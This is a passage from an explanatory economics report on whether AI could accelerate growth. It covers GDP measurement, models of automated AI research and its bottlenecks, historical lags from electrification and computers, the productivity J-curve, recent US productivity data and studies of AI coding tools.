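The argument fails if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending in the same way however rich they become. Under those conditions, more real consumption always means people are better off, and the order of events makes no difference. Real tastes are clearly not homothetic, since a starving person spends a far larger share on food than a billionaire does. But no data exist on how people would spend incomes hundreds of times higher than today's, so the argument can show only that GDP might miss an acceleration.

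Trammell himself thinks GDP growth could rise far above today's rate, because output in a fully automated economy can grow as fast as machines can build more machines. He notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and sees no reason why machines should have a lower limit. His central case is therefore that growth would reach at least a million times today's rate if AI automates everything, though he gives a one-in-four chance that it would peak at no more than ten times today's rate.

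Trammell also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently limits growth before it has risen tenfold. Combining the two gives a 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, or roughly 20% a year in the United States. These are personal guesses, but they show that he considers slow GDP growth after full automation a serious possibility, though not the most likely result.

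Unlike the weak links in production, such a limit could arise even when machines do all the work. It would also be poor evidence of failure, because in some cases a government could raise measured growth by banning the scarce thing, such as renting natural beaches, even though the ban would make people worse off.

### Other measures for particular questions

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes measuring living standards by how much people pay to avoid a small risk of death. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, gives an example. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they value a life at $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

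It equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the satisfaction they get from one more dollar. The value of that extra dollar changes at a rate equal to people's impatience minus the interest rate, because they would otherwise save more or less than they do. Growth in lifetime satisfaction is therefore:

growth in the value of a life + rate of impatience − interest rate

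This calculation doesn't need a price index. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put the three terms at 6.0%, 1% and 4.7% a year, which gives growth of 2.3% a year, or about a sevenfold rise over the period. Another way of estimating the value of a life gives a fivefold rise, while conventional methods give a doubling.

The result is fragile, however. If the right interest rate is 4 points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime satisfaction has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the 2.3% version shows a fall of 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. People may also value their lives more for reasons unrelated to prosperity, such as a loss of belief in heaven.

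Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP. The best choice depends on the question.

| Question | Useful measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the physical economy expanding? | Energy use; output of steel, robots and housing | Efficient machines produce more with less energy, as light bulbs do |
| Are people healthier? | Life expectancy; deaths from particular diseases | They leave out everything else that people value |
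| How much better off are people? | GDP-B; Jones and Klenow's index; the value of a statistical life | They depend on surveys or uncertain assumptions |
| How fast is AI production growing? | Korinek and McKelvey's estimates | Benchmark scores may not reflect economic value |
| Can a government afford its debts and pensions? | GDP at current prices; wages and profits | They leave out the benefits of free goods |

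These measures can also help test whether GDP is failing to reflect an acceleration. If energy use, robot production and life expectancy all began to rise several times faster while GDP kept growing at 2% a year, Trammell's argument would be the natural explanation. If they also stayed on their old trends, the likelier explanation would be that better AI had not yet changed much outside computing.

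## Can automated research outrun the rising difficulty of ideas?

Charles Jones's theory ties long-run growth to the number of researchers, and therefore to population. If AI systems could do research, that number could grow with computing power instead. But ideas would presumably keep getting harder to find, so growth would accelerate only if the extra researchers more than offset the increasing difficulty.

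### The return to research

Suppose AI can do everything that AI researchers do, and a laboratory owns a fixed number of chips. The more efficient its software, the more AI researchers it can run on those chips, and they in turn improve the software. Jones's equation for new ideas shows when this loop accelerates:

1. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. Here A is the efficiency of the software and R is the number of AI researchers.
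2. With a fixed number of chips, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β).
3. Growth therefore speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ ÷ β is above 1.

The return to research, λ ÷ β, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles each time research effort doubles. Economists estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several estimates for software.

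| Kind of software | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

For comparison, the values of β that Bloom and colleagues found imply a return of 5 for computer chips and one-third for the whole American economy, if researchers never duplicate each other's work.

The next table follows two fully automated laboratories that never buy another chip. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

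| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed with a return of 1.89 | Months needed with a return of 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| Third | 6.2 | 15.9 |
| Fifth | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Tenth | 0.6 | 43 |

With the higher return, the formula reaches infinity after 43 months, so some limit not included in the formula would have to stop the process. With the lower return, the laboratory completes three doublings in that time and keeps slowing down. Published estimates of the return fall on both sides of the threshold between these two outcomes.

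### Capability and efficiency

This calculation assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds that implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead treats AI research as a list of tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of computing. Both have to improve quickly. If AI can do half the tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even unlimited efficiency can raise research output only fourfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do more and more tasks but never becomes more efficient, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of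 AI researchers, and the rising difficulty of ideas slows them down.

Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that longer tasks are harder. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, and the return is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this share depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not a probability.

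The return of 3.45 depends on treating METR's tasks, mostly in software, as a fair sample of research. The efficiency figure is even less certain. It pools four estimates, and the return would be about 1.4 using only the highest and about 0.1 using only the lowest. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most past gains in efficiency came from changes that help mainly in larger models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep training larger models, so past progress may overstate what it could achieve. However, the model may be too pessimistic in leaving out explosions driven by AI that chooses research directions better than the best people.

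### Experiments, coordination and equipment

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, though automated researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went mainly to experiments. If more thinking can't make up for fewer experiments, a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. One attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive.

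Experiments also take time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change and see the result before choosing the next one. At any moment, there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better simulators and ways of coordinating AI agents raise that limit, and what happens next depends on how fast it rises:

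- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies of an AI system can share code and results without years of training. But copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

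Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who has worked with Charles Jones on automation, calculates in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) how much bottlenecks could limit research in general. He assumes that a third of research spending goes on equipment and materials and the rest on people. He mostly sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.5, close to the median in a study of hundreds of scientific fields, though that study measured substitution between people, not machines. The table shows how much faster research could go on an unchanged budget if AI became infinitely good at the tasks it does. Several entries are his, and the others follow from his formula.

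| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up if all equipment improves without limit too | Maximum speed-up if half the spending on equipment and materials is for things AI can't improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | no limit | 36 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however capable it is. The middle column best fits pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking. The last column fits drug development and particle physics, where researchers depend on trials and accelerators. Even with bottlenecks this strong, research could speed up 36-fold if AI did all the human work. These are immediate gains, and they shrink over time if ideas keep getting harder to find.

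### Adding chips and revenue to the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. In technological feedback, better chips, for example, run more AI researchers, who improve both software and the next chips. In economic feedback, higher output pays for more research, as when a laboratory sells better AI and buys more chips with the revenue.

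The loops reinforce each other, so growth can explode even if no single loop is strong enough to cause it. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.8% through better software and another 0.3% through chips bought with the extra revenue. With either loop alone, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, but together they add 1.1%, so each round is larger.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about the work, reports that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth in the model. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, produces a singularity within six years.

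The 13% threshold is low partly because research on computer hardware has had much stronger returns than research in other sectors, which the model assumes will continue. The threshold depends only on labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks automated, so it doesn't account for differences in how much weak links limit growth. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but the speed of automation is one of the main disputes.

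Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production has the best odds but is unlikely to be the fastest loop, because it involves making physical goods, while a laboratory can copy better software immediately.

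### Besiroglu and Clancy in 2023

Matt Clancy, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch AI, debated these questions in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), when GPT-4 was new. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Assuming AI that could do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

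Besiroglu argued that AI, unlike electricity or computers, could restart the feedback loop between population and ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a longer review of the arguments, adds that growth could become explosive even without the increasing returns that ideas provide.

Clancy answered with a simple model of research in which every task is essential. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced researchers help with the rest, progress takes half as long. If each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, but each task needs 1% more hours because ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this matched the twentieth century, when extensive automation left the growth rate unchanged.

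Besiroglu replied that AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if it could not do a quarter of tasks. The weak-link formula supports the lower end of that range. If all the freed workers and equipment could move to the remaining quarter, output would rise about 7-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and 16-fold with 0.5. These gains equal about 11 and 15 years of 20% annual growth, so growth would count as explosive if automation happened that quickly. Spread over a century, the same gains would add only 2 or 3 percentage points a year to growth.

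The two men agreed that explosive growth would need automation to be either complete or much faster than in the past. Besiroglu expected it to be faster, because earlier machines replaced small parts of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, while a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. The computing used to train AI was also doubling every six months.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots might lag behind software, crops and diseases take time to develop, many professions require a licence, and audiences like to see human performers. Some intelligence would also go into contests that leave society no richer, such as rival advertising campaigns. Besiroglu thought researchers could get around many delays, for instance by testing dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy replied that the accumulation of obstacles mattered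 more than any single one.

AI capability has since advanced much as Besiroglu expected, from short tasks to ones that take people a week. Economic growth has stayed within its ordinary range, as Clancy expected. Neither forecast has been properly tested, because both were about AI that could do most human work. Newer economic models have made the disagreement more precise. Trammell has turned the objection about time into a parameter that researchers could measure, and Davidson and colleagues have worked out how fast automation can overcome bottlenecks.

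Observers of the AI industry remain divided too. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025. Some participants saw the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation of research was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the speed-up inside AI laboratories from reports of how much AI helps engineers. They estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires at least 15% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by 2.4, while a 15% gain would multiply it by 4. The gain per point appears to be rising,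 so it could reach 15%. But the estimate is based on engineers' individual work, and a laboratory's research may speed up by less if faster coding only leads to longer waits for chips.

Anthropic has sorted its own research on models into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only the totals. Even the full list wouldn't show how much sooner projects finish, because it measures how much of the work AI does.

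Measures of a whole field's progress don't separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and chips. The computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, released in 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and METR's time horizon has grown faster in recent years. Over roughly the same period, however, leading laboratories were doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the stock of AI chips was growing more than threefold a year.

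Outside computing, the evidence is mostly about the quantity and direction of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. The study compares the output of individual scientists, and productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI. More papers also do not necessarily mean faster progress.

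A study of AlphaFold2 found the opposite effect on what scientists choose to study. Once predicted structures were available for proteins that had lacked them, basic research on those proteins increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This doesn't show that the field made discoveries faster. In drug development, Bazzichi and colleagues report that AI helps most with moderately novel drugs and in firms that know the field well enough to discard false leads. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, likewise describes AI as more useful in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where there are few anomalies to learn from.

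### Faster AI research and a faster economy

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which help people produce other things. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI may learn to improve algorithms long before it can manage a hospital. Narrow progress can also come in spurts. If a calculation already runs at half its maximum speed, for example, AI can at most double that speed.

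Research in the rest of the economy also has a much lower return. Suppose AI permanently multiplied the world's research effort by ten. With Charles Jones's return of one-third, incomes would eventually be about 2.2 times what they would otherwise have been. If that gain took 20 years, it would add nearly 4 percentage points a year to growth, an enormous change by modern standards. But growth would then fall back, as it does after any one-off increase in research effort.

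A lasting acceleration in growth requires AI to automate production as well as research. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines that could do all the work of production, including making more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research. Automated research might not cause that change alone. It matters most because it would bring full automation sooner, for example by producing better robots.

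### Data that would settle the question

AI companies already hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The rate of algorithmic improvement would help most with Tadepalli's model, where knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion.

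Experiments could measure the limits on working in parallel. Trammell suggests having increasingly large groups of AI agents work for the same length of time on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. If a thousand agents achieved hardly more than a hundred, adding researchers would not be enough to sustain an explosion. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit is rising.

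The most direct test would be to hold a laboratory's staff and chips constant for a year or two while its AI improved. If progress kept speeding up, the return to research would be above the threshold, at least for a time. No leading company is likely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but a research group could try it on a smaller scale. In other fields, researchers could run an equivalent test by comparing how long projects that use AI heavily and similar ones that do not take to get from the first idea to a working material or an approved drug.

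## How long do the gains take, and have they begun?

Businesses usually need years to turn a new technology into more output, because they have to change their equipment and working methods to use it. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that a technology will disappoint, but it is not evidence of later success either, because a technology that never raises output looks much the same in its early years.

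### Electric motors in factories

Electricity is the best-known case of a long delay. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a guide to a 1990 paper by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford.

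In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. When electric motors arrived, most owners kept this layout and used each motor to turn a section of shafting for a group of machines, an arrangement engineers called "group drive".

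The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories could then be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to hold up shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and rarely had to go back. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) likewise treats the extra output from each machine and worker as more important than the energy savings.

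Electricity already provided just over half of factory power by 1919. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, as electricity's share rose to nearly 80%. Counting the firms that have adopted a technology can therefore be misleading about its effect, because the gains may depend on a later redesign.

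Much of the delay was rational, because a steam-era factory that still worked was seldom worth scrapping and electricity from public utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17. Employers also had a new reason to save labour in the 1920s, since war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the surge came from electricity and the new labour market together.

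Two findings support a large role for electricity. Industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their capital, and productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. The economist Arnold Harberger compares growth this broad to yeast, which raises the whole loaf, and growth in only a few industries to mushrooms, which pop up here and there.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

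In 1987, about two decades into the computer age, Robert Solow wrote that one could see it "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. In a 1990 paper, David suggested that the gains from computers might arrive late, as the gains from electrification had.

The gains arrived in the second half of the 1990s, when growth in output per hour roughly doubled. It stayed high until about 2004. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for American private nonfarm business show that the heaviest investment came before the fastest growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

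| Growth, % a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Capital and labour combined | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Capital per hour | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

This order fits David's account, although the first column mixes the slow early 1990s with the boom. Part of the boom also came from making computers rather than using them, and the United States made more of them at the time.

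Sceptics replied that electrification and computerisation had little in common, which David disputed with further evidence in a later paper. A stronger objection is that historians study electricity because it succeeded, so its 40-year wait shows that a late payoff is possible but not how often one comes. The computing boom was also short. American businesses had about ten years of fast growth after waiting a quarter of a century.

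AI may need less time than either. Firms can start using it on computers they already own, without building new factories. But they still have to decide who checks its work, how to reorganise teams and which services to offer, and such changes took years with earlier technologies.

### Hidden investment and the J-curve

Official statistics can also make the delay look worse than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and other things that accountants rarely record as assets. Staff doing this work produce less for sale, so measured productivity falls. Later the new methods raise output, and measured productivity rises by more than true efficiency, so the error over time traces a J-shaped curve.

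Suppose a shop has 100 workers, each selling one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them build an online ordering system and teach customers to use it. The system then adds four units a year to sales.

| Year | Workers selling goods | Goods sold | Hidden investment | Total production | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
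| 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 1.04 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 10% and then rising by almost 16%, even though true TFP never changed. The ten workers were producing something useful in year 1, and the four extra units in year 3 are the return on 20 units of earlier work.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors derive the size of the error:

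true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = h × i × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here h is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of recorded investment in the technology, and i is recorded investment as a share of output. If h is 2, i is 1%, investment grows 40% a year and the stock grows 20%, then official TFP growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If i later reaches 3%, investment growth slows to 5% a year and the stock grows 15%, then official TFP growth is 0.6 points too high. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms are still making large hidden investments.

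Measuring h is the hard part. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded ones. The researchers estimate that each dollar of research spending on a firm's books is associated with about two to three dollars of market value. But share prices also reflect monopoly profits and optimism, which this method can wrongly count as useful know-how.

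After correcting for hidden investment, mainly in software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. TFP growth slowed by 1.3 points after 2005, and the correction also raises growth before then, so hidden investment explains little of the slowdown.

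They found the effect of AI small but growing. Hidden AI investment would have had to be $107 billion in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times recorded corporate investment in AI, to explain the whole shortfall in GDP growth that year. They considered this plausible, but AI spending in earlier years had been far too small to explain the shortfall.

Some evidence points to a J-curve within individual firms. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data on early industrial users of AI, most of which suffered disruption at first and improved later. But the theory is testable only with independent evidence of hidden investment. Without it, an optimist can attribute weak productivity to that investment and strong productivity to its returns.

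### Output per hour since 2019

American output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 8 December. The rise over the three months was about 1.2%, which would compound to 4.9% if the pace lasted a year. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, and it has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019.

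Whether 2.3% is an acceleration depends on which period it is compared with. The table uses Sprague's figures for the two earlier periods of fast growth and the Bureau's for the rest.

| Baseline | Growth in output per hour, % a year | How 2.3% compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.8 points faster |
| 1947–2026 | 2.2 | about the same |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 0.7 points slower |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.0 point slower |

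Growth in output per hour has picked up since the previous business cycle, and output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.5%. But so far the pickup has only brought growth back to the post-war average, so "recovery" describes it better than "acceleration".

TFP gives weaker evidence that the gains have begun. It grew 1.0% a year in 2019–25, faster than in the previous cycle but hardly above its average of 0.9% since 1987. Its growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, while firms were using more AI. If hidden investment caused that drop, such investment must have risen by at least 0.7% of the sector's output in a single year.

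The gains are also uneven. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019, compared with 2.0% a year since 1987, and it fell slightly over the latest four quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases* list productivity increases in 2025 for 39 of 80 manufacturing industries and 15 of 30 selected service industries. Trade did better, with output per hour up 4.4% in wholesale and 2.9% in retail. Productivity in narrow industries fluctuates a lot from year to year, so we can only roughly compare them with the broad branches of the 1920s, but the gains look more concentrated in particular industries than spread across the economy.

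Workers have received little of the recent gain. Hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the latest four quarters, less than a third as fast as output per hour. Labour's share of output is at a record low. Rapid automation could explain this, but so could greater power for companies to raise prices or hold down pay, which makes the low share poor evidence about what caused the growth.

### Investment, hiring and revised data

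AI can raise output per hour by raising total factor productivity (TFP), if firms get more from the same resources, or by raising capital per hour, if they have so far only bought more computers and software. Output per hour grew 0.7 points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. TFP accounts for 0.4 points of that increase, and extra capital per hour for most of the rest.

The investment is certainly large now. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, by the first official estimate, spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and software spending at 9.6%. Software investment had already grown 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024. The Indeed Hiring Lab notes that the Bureau treats software investment as a rough indicator of AI adoption.

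Yet the services provided by all business capital grew 2.6% a year in 2019–24, only slightly faster than the 2.4% in 2007–19. In 2024 information-processing equipment contributed just 0.3 percentage points to that growth, less than the year before. The AI investment boom therefore cannot explain much of the pickup through 2024, though it could matter more for 2025 and 2026.

Cautious hiring can also raise productivity for a while. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month and that payrolls fell in November. This pattern could last if AI lets firms do without extra staff, but if firms are asking more of the people they have, they will eventually need to hire, and productivity growth will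 slow.

The pandemic caused a different distortion. Many less-skilled workers lost their jobs in 2020, which made the remaining workforce more skilled on average and temporarily raised output per hour. That effect has since faded, and skill and experience contributed no more to the growth of labour input in 2019–25 than in 2007–19.

Statisticians also revise their figures, often by a lot. Later estimates for the most recent quarters come from the Bureau, Quartz (2026) and FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Two of the first estimates come from Newsroom America.

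| Quarter | First estimate, % at an annual rate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| First, 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

The average revision was 0.9 points, about as large as the whole pickup since the previous cycle. The latest increase came mainly from new output data, after the Commerce Department raised its estimate of the quarter's GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

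Revising one quarter hardly changes a seven-year average, but revising several years at once can change it noticeably. A year earlier, The Productivity Institute put growth since the end of 2019 at 2.0% a year. Adding a year of 2.4% growth would raise that average to only about 2.1%, so most of the rise from 2.0% to 2.3% must come from revisions to earlier data.

Measured hours may still be too low. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that the data used to correct the employment figures leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If statisticians miss 1% of hours, they overstate output per hour by about 1%. That error would add 0.15 percentage points a year to measured growth if it had built up over the whole period since 2019, but a full point to a single year's growth if it had arisen within that year.

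Comparing the United States with Europe partly tests whether AI caused the American pickup, because European firms can buy the same AI. Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after 2004, but most did not share the American pickup. In the first years after the pandemic, output per hour grew much more slowly in the euro area than in the United States. Europe's energy crisis and its subsidies to keep workers in their jobs explain some of that gap, but Europe also lagged during the computer boom of the 1990s, despite having access to the same technology.

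### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to look for an effect of AI use, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. In experiments at three companies covering 4,867 developers, those randomly given an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The margin of error was wide, roughly 20 percentage points either way.

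Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains from writing code through to publishing finished software. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing developers at the same date would have been less reliable, since some apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

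The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
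| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this work. In the earlier example of the house builder, that elasticity would cap the gain at 26%, no matter how much design work software did.

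The study was not a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were pulling ahead before they adopted the tools. As a check, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI. They could not measure quality directly, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

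New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome browser's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces in the study. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar result for books, where new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

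Estimates for all programmers are smaller than those for adopters. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined over 30 million commits and found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. It estimated that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Results for early agents were also mixed. In a 2025 randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive.

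Even the larger estimate implies a modest effect on national productivity so far. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so producing 30% more of it would raise GDP by about 0.6%, or 0.2 percentage points a year over three years, if the extra software were as valuable as the rest. Better software may also help other industries, but only once it is in use.

### How many years of data a change in trend requires

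Output per hour fluctuates so much that a small change in its trend takes many years to detect. A rough calculation treats each quarter's growth as the trend plus an independent random error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an economist needs about:

years of data = (2.8 × s ÷ d)² ÷ 4

In this formula, d is the change in the trend and s is the standard deviation of quarterly growth at annual rates, which measures how far quarters typically stray from the average. Over the six quarters to September 2026, s was about 2 percentage points, and it could easily reach 3 in a more volatile period.

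| Change in trend, points a year | Years needed if s is 2 | Years needed if s is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Cowen's forecast of AI's effect) | 31 | 71 |
| 0.8 (pickup since the previous cycle) | 12 | 28 |
| 1.6 (the 1990s boom) | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old trend is known exactly and that the data need no revision. An economist who picks the starting date after seeing the data needs even more evidence. The pickup since 2019 is therefore a borderline case after almost seven years.

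AI's effect could hardly have begun before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 15 full quarters since then are enough to detect an increase of about 1.4 points a year if s is 2, or 2.2 points if it is 3. A smaller effect could already be present but be too small to detect in the national figures.

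## What each view predicts for AI and growth

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasts of up to one or two percentage points fit the stagnation and steady-growth views, since earlier inventions had effects of about that size. Double-digit forecasts depend on machines restarting the feedback loop on which the acceleration view is based.

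### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate. He used Hulten's theorem, under which cost savings on particular tasks raise TFP by roughly the tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the percentage saving. If deliveries make up 5% of GDP and become 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 1%.

Acemoglu's calculation has four steps:

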